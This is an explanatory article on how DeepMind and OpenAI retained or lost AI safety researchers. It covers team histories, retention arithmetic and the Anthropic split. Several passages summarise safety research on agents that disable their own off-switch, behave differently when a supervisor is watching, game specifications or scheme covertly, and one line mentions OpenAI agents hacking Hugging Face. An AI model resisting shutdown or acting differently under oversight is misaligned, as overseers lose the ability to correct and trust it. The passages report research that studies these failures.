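# Staff retention in DeepMind's and OpenAI's AI safety teams

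## The two safety teams and what counts as leaving

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Since 2016 both companies have employed researchers whose job is to keep such systems from doing severe harm. Several of DeepMind's early safety researchers stayed for years. OpenAI lost a large part of its safety staff in 2020 and 2021, when a group left and founded the rival company Anthropic, and lost many more in 2024. DeepMind's safety team also had resignations in 2026. The size of the contrast depends on whom one counts and what one means by leaving.

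Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its laboratories, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in San Francisco at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It now has a commercial arm, which a nonprofit foundation controls.

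### What a technical safety team does

A technical safety team does research and engineering on AI systems. Policy staff, ethicists and content moderators also work on "safety" in the everyday sense, but they do a different job, and many of them would not call AGI their main concern.

An early joint project between the two companies gives a fair idea of the work. Jan Leike, who had recently joined DeepMind's technical AI safety team, explained it to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. The worry is that a designer will give a powerful system a goal that is easy to write down but slightly wrong, and that the system will pursue it very effectively. So the researchers tried to have the system learn its goal from people. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. A person watched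 pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A neural network, the "reward predictor", learned to predict those choices and turned its predictions into a score. An ordinary learning algorithm then trained the robot to maximise that score.

The team was as interested in the failures as in the backflip. When people stopped giving feedback partway through training, the robot drifted into movements that the predictor had never seen. The predictor still scored them with full confidence, and the robot learned strange, unintended behaviour. Alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, consists largely of finding such faults in weak systems before strong ones have them. The training technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies now use it to train chatbots.

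The work has since moved much closer to products. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a DeepMind team that monitors the reasoning models write out before answering, sets up realistic situations in which a model could commit sabotage, and studies models' internal workings. The team also helps administer Google's company-wide rules for dangerous capabilities.

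### How the teams began, and what became of them

DeepMind's interest in safety came from its founders, particularly Legg. They cared about the risks of AGI in 2010, when almost no other organisation worked on them and doing so didn't help a researcher's reputation. The company has had a dedicated safety team since 2016. Legg co-authored the backflip paper, later became the team's executive sponsor, and leads the company's AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The team has therefore had the same senior ally throughout. By the end of 2019 it had grown into a "technical AGI group" of three teams, with Leike leading the agent alignment team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

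OpenAI's team began with two people. In August 2016 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dario Amodei from Google Brain. Amodei was a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how machine-learning systems cause accidents. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote it, joined first as an intern and then full-time, according to OpenAI's *Team update* from when the company had 45 staff. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks, at a time when OpenAI had about 55 people.

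Amodei also told Wiblin that the two companies were very similar in their view of AI and their attention to safety, and that OpenAI differed mainly in trying to stay smaller. Leike, at DeepMind, hoped for more joint projects. Nothing either man described in those years would have led an outsider to expect such different staffing histories.

TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (November 2017) still introduced Amodei as the lead for safety research. He became research director in 2018 and later vice-president of research, and in those jobs he led the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano led alignment research from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Amodei, who founded OpenAI's safety team, had stopped running it about two years before he left OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether he counts as a departure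 from the team.

Both companies have since renamed and rearranged their teams. In May 2022, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) advertised jobs on two teams. The Alignment team explored many approaches in small projects, and the Scalable Alignment team tried to make the most promising ones work on the largest models. The two teams evolved into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT).

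At the end of 2020, OpenAI's main alignment group was the Reflection team, later renamed the Alignment team. Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). In 2023, 80,000 Hours introduced him as OpenAI's head of alignment since 2021 and as co-leader of its new Superalignment project with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

| Company | Team | Period | Leading people |
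|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Technical AI safety team; three teams by 2019 | from 2016 | Shane Legg as senior ally; Jan Leike (agent alignment, 2019) |
| DeepMind | Alignment; Scalable Alignment | in place by 2022 | Rohin Shah; Geoffrey Irving |
| Google DeepMind | ASAT | since 2024 | Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr at first; Shah in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety team | from 2016 | Dario Amodei, until 2018 |
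| OpenAI | Reflection, later Alignment | in place by 2020 | Paul Christiano (head of alignment research to 2021); Jan Leike (from 2021) |
| OpenAI | Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam |
| OpenAI | Alignment, Preparedness, Safety Systems and others | 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro (Preparedness, since February 2026) |

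*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) notes that the last of these leaders came to OpenAI from Anthropic. Safety staff move to OpenAI as well as away from it.

### Retention, turnover and growth

People confuse three measures when they argue about these teams. Cohort retention is the share of a fixed group of people who are still with the employer after a stated time. Turnover is the number of people who leave in a period, divided by the average headcount in that period. Headcount growth is the change in the team's size, divided by its size at the start.

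If five members of a 10-person team leave over three years and the team hires 25 people who all stay, it ends with 30 members. Its growth is 200 per cent, and its cohort retention is 50 per cent because five of the original 10 remain. Its average headcount, taken as the midpoint between start and end, is 20, so five departures give a turnover of 25 per cent over the three years, or about 8 per cent a year. A recruiter could truthfully say that the team has trebled and that few people leave in any given year, while a critic could truthfully say that half of the original members have left.

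Turnover is also the same whether the leavers were original members or later recruits. A team that stays at 20 people by replacing five leavers has 25 per cent turnover. Its retention is 75 per cent if all five were original members, but 100 per cent if all five were recruits who joined and left within the period.

In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that the Reflection team had seven members at the end of 2020 and that four of them were still at the company about 20 months later, a retention rate of 57 per cent. Over the same period, OpenAI's alignment staff grew to roughly 30 researchers. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the 30 includes every team that did alignment research, but it is fairly clear that the group grew fast while three of its seven earlier members left. Because the Reflection team was so small,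 one more resignation would have lowered its retention rate by 14 percentage points.

DeepMind's safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, nearly doubling overall. This is good evidence that Google kept funding the work, but the team could have grown this much even if most of its early members had left.

Cohort retention is a suitable measure of whether DeepMind keeps its people better, provided that both companies' cohorts are tracked for the same length of time and drawn from staff lists at the starting date. The time periods need to match because almost any group will have kept most of its members after one year and lost many of them after eight. The starting list matters because a cohort made up of DeepMind researchers now well known for their long service would have an excellent retention rate only because it excluded the people who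 left early.

### Leaving the team, the company or the work

A researcher can leave a safety team in several ways, and they mean different things for the employer and for the field.

People sometimes leave a safety team but stay at the company. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. That made the team's retention zero, even though all seven were still at the company at the time. The same problem affects Superalignment, which has not existed since May 2024. OpenAI has closed and rearranged teams so often that only a count of who is still at the company gives a usable comparison with DeepMind. Even so, people can leave the company after their team closes. Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that she had left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it disbanded two of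 its safety teams, according to Courthouse News.

People can also stay at the company but leave their research area. Chris Olah led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a neural network, before co-founding Anthropic. Several members of his team stayed at OpenAI, but *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* acknowledged that by August 2022 most of them no longer worked on interpretability. A retention table would count these people as retained, though OpenAI had lost most of the research programme.

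The reverse case is a researcher who leaves the company and carries on with the work elsewhere. DeepMind lost Leike to OpenAI in 2021, but the move was roughly neutral for the field as a whole. In January 2021, after Christiano had announced his exit, a commenter in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* asked what alignment research was left at the company and was told that Leike had just joined to lead it. Such a move counts fully as a departure when judging an employer, but hardly at all when judging whether fewer people in the world are working on AI safety. For that second question, only researchers who drop the subject altogether count as leaving.

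### Who is on the list

Deciding whom to count is harder. A list could cover a team's roster or everyone who joined the company because of safety, whatever their job. For OpenAI in 2020, the two lists give nearly opposite impressions. On the Reflection roster, four of seven people stayed and none went to Anthropic. Hilton used this to reject the claim that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. But the roster misses a good part of what happened because it leaves out Amodei, who was a vice-president by then, and Olah, whose interpretability team was separate. Hilton later added that the roster figure did not give a complete picture of the split. In March 2026 he warned that many of the claims in his post were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. Altman had also reviewed a draft before publication. These caveats do not make the count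 of seven wrong, and anyone can check it against the names on a published paper.

A list by motive is much harder to draw up. Hilton's impression in 2022, not based on a survey, was that only a minority of OpenAI employees would name existential risk from AI (the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) as their main reason for joining. The proportion was higher among people in safety jobs, and some employees came to care about the risk only after they arrived. A list by motive is also biased toward people who leave. Someone outside the safety team who joined because of safety becomes visible on leaving to found a company like Anthropic, while someone with the same motives who stays in an ordinary research job, at OpenAI or DeepMind, probably never gets listed. Counting by motive therefore tends to overstate departures, especially at the company whose staff left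 as a group.

It has also become harder to say who belongs to a safety team. In 2024, DeepMind's had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. Since then, Shah and Farquhar write, the work on severe risks from new models has spread from ASAT to a large number of teams across Google. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI foundation's safety and security committee, testified in 2026 that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). His total included the alignment team, as well as the staff who build guardrails, write the rules for model behaviour and carry out investigations. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes the task of one of the company's alignment research groups as training models to follow what users intend and to report their own limitations honestly.

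The choice of denominator can determine the conclusion. Ten resignations are 5 per cent of a staff of 200 but 25 per cent of a team of 40. A fair comparison would start with a dated roster of technical safety researchers at each company, follow both groups for the same number of years, and count only departures from the company. Senior people who cared about safety but held other jobs, especially Amodei, would need a separate count, because they are too important to leave out and no comparable list exists for DeepMind.

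## DeepMind's first safety researchers: who stayed and who left, 2016–2025

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., November 2017), which presented a set of small test worlds for learning agents, provides a usable list of DeepMind's early safety researchers. Its eight authors, who all gave DeepMind as an affiliation, were Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg. Leike and Ortega have since left the company. Krakovna, Everitt and Legg stayed for years, and the evidence on Martic, Lefrancq and Orseau is incomplete.

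Nobody could have chosen these eight people based on their later careers. But it is an author list, so it misses anyone on the safety team who was working on something else that autumn. Legg is also a founder of DeepMind, so his staying is poor evidence of how well the company keeps its employees. Everitt listed the Australian National University as a second affiliation, so he may not yet have been a full-time employee.

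### The problems they worked on

A gridworld is a board of squares, here at most 10 by 10, on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. By default the agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal, and it learns only from these points. The researchers kept a second score, hidden from the agent, for what they wanted it to do. If the two scores differ, the designer has described the goal wrongly or incompletely, which is a specification problem. Problems where the scores are the same are about robustness, because the agent has the right goal but has to cope with, for example, a changed environment or an adversary.

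In one of these worlds, a box stands between the agent and the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a longer route that pushes it to the right, where the agent could still move it back. The short route earns more visible reward because each extra step loses a point, but a hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and five for a box against a wall. An agent that optimises only the visible reward will therefore push the box into the corner. Researchers call this a side effect, meaning harm that the designer would obviously mind but forgot to penalise, like a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room.

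When Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) introduced the work on DeepMind's website, in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, they pointed out that most technical safety research had until then been theoretical. The gridworlds let researchers run experiments, and the team tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly by the hidden score on the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm can pursue a score it can't observe. The team did not solve any of the eight problems it had set out. Krakovna and Everitt each spent years on questions of this kind.

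### Where the eight went

| Author | Path after November 2017 | Latest date at DeepMind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Led agent alignment; moved to OpenAI | Around the start of 2021 | Left |
| Pedro Ortega | Led the Safety Analysis Team; then Kosen Labs; then founded Daios | Probably early 2021 or later | Left before May 2024 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Side effects, specification gaming, tests for scheming | July 2026 or later | Stayed |
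| Tom Everitt | Incentives, causal models of agents | November 2025 | Stayed |
| Shane Legg | Executive sponsor of the safety team | October 2024 or later | Stayed (founder) |
| Laurent Orseau | Search algorithms and learning theory | Probably 2023 | Unconfirmed after 2023 |
| Miljan Martic | Co-wrote a safety paper in March 2021 | November 2017; an undated profile suggests later | Unconfirmed |
| Andrew Lefrancq | Unconfirmed | November 2017 | Unconfirmed |

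Leike, Krakovna and Ortega joined DeepMind at about the same time. Business Insider reported the three hirings together and noted that it was unclear when DeepMind had formed its safety group. Leike had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where, according to FHI, he worked on a joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knew people at both companies before joining DeepMind. In 2018 he was recruiting for DeepMind and told Wiblin and Harris that the safety team would love to hire more people with a PhD in machine learning or similar experience.

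At DeepMind, according to AXRP, Leike worked on learning from human feedback and on recursive reward modelling, in which already-trained AI systems help people judge the next, more capable system. He left for OpenAI in early 2021 and resigned from there in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He publicly explained why he left OpenAI, but his reasons for leaving DeepMind are unconfirmed. His departure was a serious loss for DeepMind because he had led both the gridworlds paper and the agent alignment team.

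Ortega, who led a group at DeepMind called the Safety Analysis Team, has left the company, but the date of his departure is uncertain. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as the last author of *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, from March 2021, with Martic, Legg and six others. By May 2024 he described himself as a former DeepMind team lead and a former vice-president of research at Kosen Labs. He had therefore already left a second senior job, which suggests that he left DeepMind some time before 2024. His current company is Daios, which he calls an "AGI startup". In *CV and Bio*, he still lists basic questions in AGI safety as part of his research.

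The March 2021 paper is also the latest dated evidence of Martic's safety work, but co-authorship doesn't prove he was still a DeepMind employee. An undated profile, me.sh's *Miljan Martic*, describes him as a senior research engineer and team lead at DeepMind, promoted from research engineer. It may well be right, but such profiles can stay online for years after someone changes jobs. Lefrancq's career after the gridworlds paper is unconfirmed.

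Orseau seems to have stayed at DeepMind but moved away from safety. Google DeepMind's publication list includes a paper he presented at a 2023 conference, on a method for searching possible sequences of moves. The bibliography *Laurent Orseau* lists further papers up to May 2025, most with titles about search and learning theory. If he was still at the company then, he would count as retained, although the safety team had in practice lost him.

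Legg was still the safety team's executive sponsor in October 2024, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). In early 2021 he co-wrote safety papers with Everitt, Ortega and Martic. The gridworlds group was evidently still producing joint work around the time Leike left, though some of that work must have begun earlier. None of these four is known to have followed Leike to OpenAI.

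### Victoria Krakovna: from side effects to scheming

Before joining DeepMind, Krakovna earned a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and worked as an engineer at Google. She had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks to humanity's survival, with the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind by early 2021, so the three recruits must have arrived around the end of 2016.

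Her earlier research at DeepMind dealt with side effects and with specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its goal as written without doing what its designer meant. Side effects are hard to penalise because every action has some effect, and the designer has to decide what to compare it with. The obvious comparison is with a world in which the agent did nothing. Leike and colleagues explained in the gridworlds paper why this can go wrong. If doing nothing would have led to a bad outcome, preventing that outcome counts as a side effect, so the agent may avoid helping, or it may finish its task and then undo the good it has done. Alternatively, the designer can compare the result with the starting position and penalise changes that the agent couldn't reverse. This handles the box in the corner, but works only if the starting position is worth preserving.

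Krakovna also studied power-seeking, the tendency of an agent to gather resources and options because they help with almost any goal. In March 2023 she posted an outline of the DeepMind alignment team's strategy. That August she argued that people discussing AI risk should talk about what systems can do and avoid the word "intelligence". By 2024 she and other DeepMind researchers had mentored scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and in February 2025 her team released a short course on AGI safety.

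Her main subject by then was scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In July 2025, Krakovna (2025) described a paper that tested whether current models were capable of scheming. A model that can't work out how its overseers monitor it, or can't get round them, is unlikely to scheme successfully whatever its goals are. Such tests offer less reassurance as models improve, because they can't distinguish a capable but harmless model from a dangerous one. Her later work has therefore turned to propensity, meaning whether a model schemes when it has the chance.

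Propensity tests often use honeypots, situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In a 2026 comment, Krakovna wanted to reserve the word for realistic tests that give strong evidence of misalignment if the model misbehaves. She would not count a test in which a model resorts to blackmail, because the scenario is unrealistic and the model is under threat rather than simply given an opportunity to misbehave.

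One of the 2017 gridworlds was an early version of the same experiment. The agent could cross a certain tile on its way to the goal, and was punished for this only if a supervisor was present. The supervisor was there in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent could see whether it was there. The researchers wanted the agent to behave the same in both cases. This test is much harder to build for a language model, which may recognise an artificial situation and behave well for that reason. Krakovna, who worked on this problem at the start, has changed topics several times and is working on it now.

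As of June 2026, Krakovna's MATS page listed her as a member of ASAT, with a focus on testing for scheming propensity. Her profile on the forum LessWrong still describes her as a research scientist at DeepMind and includes a post about OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face in July 2026. She has therefore been at the company for nearly 10 years.

Why Krakovna stayed at DeepMind is unconfirmed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety as a graduate student, after getting involved in the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning. When she joined DeepMind, she tweeted that she was "excited to be part of this amazing team!" Her conviction that AI safety matters is a reason to work in the field, but it doesn't explain why she stayed at DeepMind rather than moving to OpenAI or Anthropic. Leike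 presumably shared that conviction, and he left DeepMind for OpenAI and later joined Anthropic.

### Tom Everitt: incentives and causal models

Everitt has kept much closer to one method, causal modelling. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, he and Ryan Carey, a researcher there, founded a working group in late 2020 that used causal models to study the incentives of AI systems. Ortega and Legg helped write one of its first papers.

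Another gridworld shows why such a method would be useful. An agent has to walk down a corridor to its goal, and one square of the corridor switches it off half of the time. It can disable the switch by taking a detour of a few extra steps to press a button. Crossing the square without doing so carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the 50 points for reaching the goal, so an agent that maximises its reward will learn to press the button, although its designers would like it to be indifferent to interruption.

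Everitt's approach lets the designer find this fault on paper before training the agent, instead of by training it and watching what it does. The designer draws a diagram with nodes for the agent's decision, whether the agent is switched off, and the reward, then adds an arrow wherever one affects another. In the corridor, an arrow runs from the decision to the switch-off node and another from there to the reward, so the agent can gain by influencing whether people can switch it off.

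Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out rules for reading such diagrams. They covered four concepts:

- Value of information: the agent would do better if it could observe a variable before it decides.
- Value of control: the agent would do better if it could set the variable itself.
- Response incentive: the agent's best decision has to change when the variable changes.
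- Control incentive: the agent gains by influencing the variable through its decision.

They proved that their rules are "sound and complete", which means that if the diagram fails the test for an incentive, no system that fits the diagram has that incentive, and if it passes, at least one such system does. The method can therefore rule out a bad incentive, but it can only show that one is possible, because the diagram leaves out how strong each effect is. It also depends on the designer drawing the right diagram, which is manageable for a corridor and much harder for a large language model.

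From 2023 the work shifted from agents' incentives towards what an agent is and what it has to know. The group's website, Causal Incentives, lists a conference tutorial from that year and a later definition of intention in causal terms. The DeepMind team also developed algorithms that try to discover agents by identifying the parts of a system that behave as though they had goals.

In 2024 Everitt and Jon Richens showed that an agent which copes well with changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The paper received an honourable mention in the outstanding paper awards at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Shah and colleagues noted that if any sufficiently robust agent must contain a causal model, some causal tools are likely to apply to powerful agents however their developers built them.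 This would weaken a possible objection that causal diagrams are a convenience for researchers and have little to do with how a trained network works. Everitt (2025) qualified the result in June, reporting that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new tasks than to handle a changed environment.

In November 2025, eight years after the gridworlds paper, Everitt's Bluesky profile described him as an AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and leader of the causal incentives group. His reasons for staying are also unconfirmed, but his publications show that he pursued one research programme for at least five years. Krakovna, by contrast, moved from small simulated agents to the company's most advanced models. Evidently, researchers could stay at DeepMind whether or not they changed topics.

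### Leavers from the later team

The gridworlds list omits DeepMind safety researchers who didn't work on that paper, some of whom also left before 2026. The most senior example is Geoffrey Irving, who came from OpenAI in 2019 and was still recruiting for the Scalable Alignment team in May 2022. By October 2024 he was no longer among the leaders of its successor, ASAT. The exact date of his departure is unconfirmed.

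DeepMind gained one senior alignment researcher from OpenAI in 2019, Irving, and lost one to OpenAI in 2021, Leike. The two moves nearly cancel out in a count of senior alignment researchers who moved between the companies. Counting only one of them would make the company that gained the researcher look like the more attractive employer in those years.

Richard Ngo and Jonathan Uesato also left DeepMind's safety team before 2026. Their departure dates are unconfirmed, as is the size of the team when each left, so a turnover rate can't be calculated from the three departures. They still show that the team was losing a small but steady number of researchers well before the resignations of 2026, and that not everyone stayed as long as Krakovna and Everitt.

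### What the team's growth leaves open

The safety team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2024, when it had between 30 and 50 people. It must therefore have had roughly 16 to 26 at the start of 2023.

A team in the middle of that range would have grown from 21 people to 40. It could have done so by keeping all 21 original members and hiring 19 people, or by losing 10 of the 21 and hiring 29, which would mean about 52 per cent stayed. DeepMind could make the retention rate clear by saying how many of the original members left over those 20 months.

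Some of the safety team's new members already worked at the company. Irpan moved to the team in July 2024 after eight years in robotics at Google (Irpan, 2024). He had been there longer than his manager and the two managers before that, and he felt he needed a change. His move took a researcher from robotics and added one to safety, leaving the company's total unchanged. Transfers like this let a large laboratory keep researchers who want a change and enlarge its safety team without hiring from outside. Both are good for safety research, but enlarging the team has no bearing on whether safety researchers stay.

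Across DeepMind as a whole, departures rose relative to hiring, according to figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical staff (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two, which means it was still growing.

Zeki's ratio can fall because DeepMind hires fewer people, even if departures don't rise. It also covers every kind of researcher and advanced engineer, with no separate number for safety. Still, it gives a reason to be careful with the team's growth in 2023 and 2024, when the whole company was hiring far more people than it lost and any team could grow easily. The growth figures also start after Leike left, so they don't include the largest confirmed loss among the gridworlds paper's co-authors.

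## The departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. At least 11 others left that winter, and most joined his new company, Anthropic. None of the Reflection team's seven members went with him, but OpenAI lost the people who had directed its safety work and several of those who had built GPT-3.

### Who left, and in what order

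Amodei's colleagues heard the news at a staff meeting earlier in December. OpenAI (2020) said publicly that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research.

More than a handful of people left. Jack Clark, the policy director, and Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, announced their departures on Twitter. Readers of *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* identified many of the others. They passed on a report from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had also left. They also worked out from LinkedIn profiles that Dario's sister Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February.

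| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | December 2020 (announced) | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
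| Sam McCandlish | Research on how models improve with size | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Ben Mann | GPT-3; safety and security working groups | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Safety team | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
| Jacob Jackson | Unconfirmed | Winter 2020–21 | His own project, Same Energy |
| Nicholas Joseph | Unconfirmed | January 2021 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led the Reflection team | End of January 2021 | Alignment Research Center |
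| Amanda Askell | Policy team | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | Unconfirmed | Anthropic |
| Kamal Ndousse | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Anthropic |

Most of the job descriptions come from a list of leavers that Howie Lempel posted in 2022 in the comments under *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He had compiled it for private use, partly from LinkedIn, and warned that he had almost no inside knowledge of the company. The list is probably reliable on who went to Anthropic, but it may omit others who left. Jared Kaplan, another founder of Anthropic, is not in the table because he had only been a consultant to OpenAI.

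Only Olah, Henighan and Christiano clearly held technical safety jobs when they left. Clark, Askell and Hernandez worked on policy, and Brown and McCandlish worked mainly on large language models. A count of technical safety researchers would therefore make that winter's losses look small. It would leave out both Amodeis, even though Daniela oversaw the safety and policy teams and Dario had founded the safety team.

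### What they said at the time

Nobody quoted in OpenAI's statement mentioned a disagreement. Amodei had thanked Altman in front of the staff and told them, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship with the new company and that OpenAI's focus on research, particularly on safety, had never been stronger.

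OpenAI announced a reorganisation in the same statement. Mira Murati became senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman described making AI safer as a key part of her new role. Murati said OpenAI would put its models into products carefully and use the experience to learn how to deploy them safely. It had launched its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3, earlier that year. So OpenAI was tying safety research more closely to its products just as Amodei's group was planning a company with less emphasis on products. This is the best clue from the time that their strategies differed, although neither side presented it as a reason for the split.

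The politeness is weak evidence that they parted on good terms. Lawyers were negotiating the group's exit, and the people involved had good reason to be careful. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who later reported on OpenAI's exit contracts, thought Anthropic's leaders and OpenAI had probably promised not to criticise each other.

In April 2021, Christiano announced on the Alignment Forum that he was working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new nonprofit. ARC would study intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. He had spent the months since January planning, doing some theoretical work and taking time off. He was ARC's only researcher at the time and hoped to build a small team to work on theory. He thought there was a good chance that this work would greatly improve alignment within a few years and that leading laboratories would adopt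 the results.

This research plan was a plausible reason to leave a company that mostly ran experiments on large models, but it doesn't rule out other reasons. Christiano was more direct in August 2022, when he wrote in the discussion under Hilton's post that safety-minded staff had pushed back against several decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was connected with many of the departures, "though not directly my own". By then he had been out of OpenAI for 19 months and was openly criticising its effect on the pace of AI, so he had little reason to protect the company. His comment is therefore fairly good evidence that such disputes mattered to others and that they did not directly cause his own exit.

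Christiano's later career also suggests that he kept a working relationship with both OpenAI and Anthropic. ARC went on to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and TIME wrote that both companies consulted it on whether to release a model. Christiano became a trustee of Anthropic and worked for the US government on evaluating advanced AI. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

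### The quarrel among the leaders

A much less friendly account appeared more than five years after the split. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. According to her article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, the departing employees' concerns about safety were real but mixed up with a long struggle over power and credit.

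The first serious dispute she describes came in 2017, when Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel.

That autumn, an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei regarded the idea as close to treason and considered resigning, which he did about three years later.

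Musk left in early 2018, and Altman took on a larger role. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that this conflicted with Altman's promise.

Another fight was over the early GPT models. Brockman wanted to join the language project, which Daniela Amodei led with the researcher Alec Radford, but she refused to let him. When Altman asked her to find a way to include Brockman, she offered to stop leading the project instead. Dario, then research director, told a staff meeting that Radford didn't want to work with Brockman, which embarrassed Radford. Brockman stayed off the project. Dario also felt that Altman played down his contribution, and he was angry to learn only by chance that Altman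 and Brockman were about to meet Barack Obama.

In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board about Amodei's promotion to vice-president. Amodei would report directly to Altman and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

The truce lasted only a few months. Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied making the claim, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she answered him point by point.

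Late in 2020, Altman visited Dario at home and asked him to stay. Dario said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board instead of to Altman, and did not have to work with Brockman. Coming after the dispute over Altman's promises, the first condition strongly suggests that Dario had lost trust in him.

Amodei also had a different company in mind. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a long memo about two kinds of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI brings. Amodei thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market.

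According to To Vima, the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees had left within weeks. The 10 other people in the table who went to Anthropic fit that description well, although Askell seems to have left a little later than the rest.

The plan to sell AGI to rival governments was plainly a safety issue, and much of the memo was about safety too. The fights over the Obama meeting and the language project look more like ordinary office politics. But safety and office politics are hard to separate here, because anyone who expects AGI to be dangerous has good reason to care who runs the company that builds it and whether that person keeps promises, and could reasonably leave over a broken promise about who was in charge.

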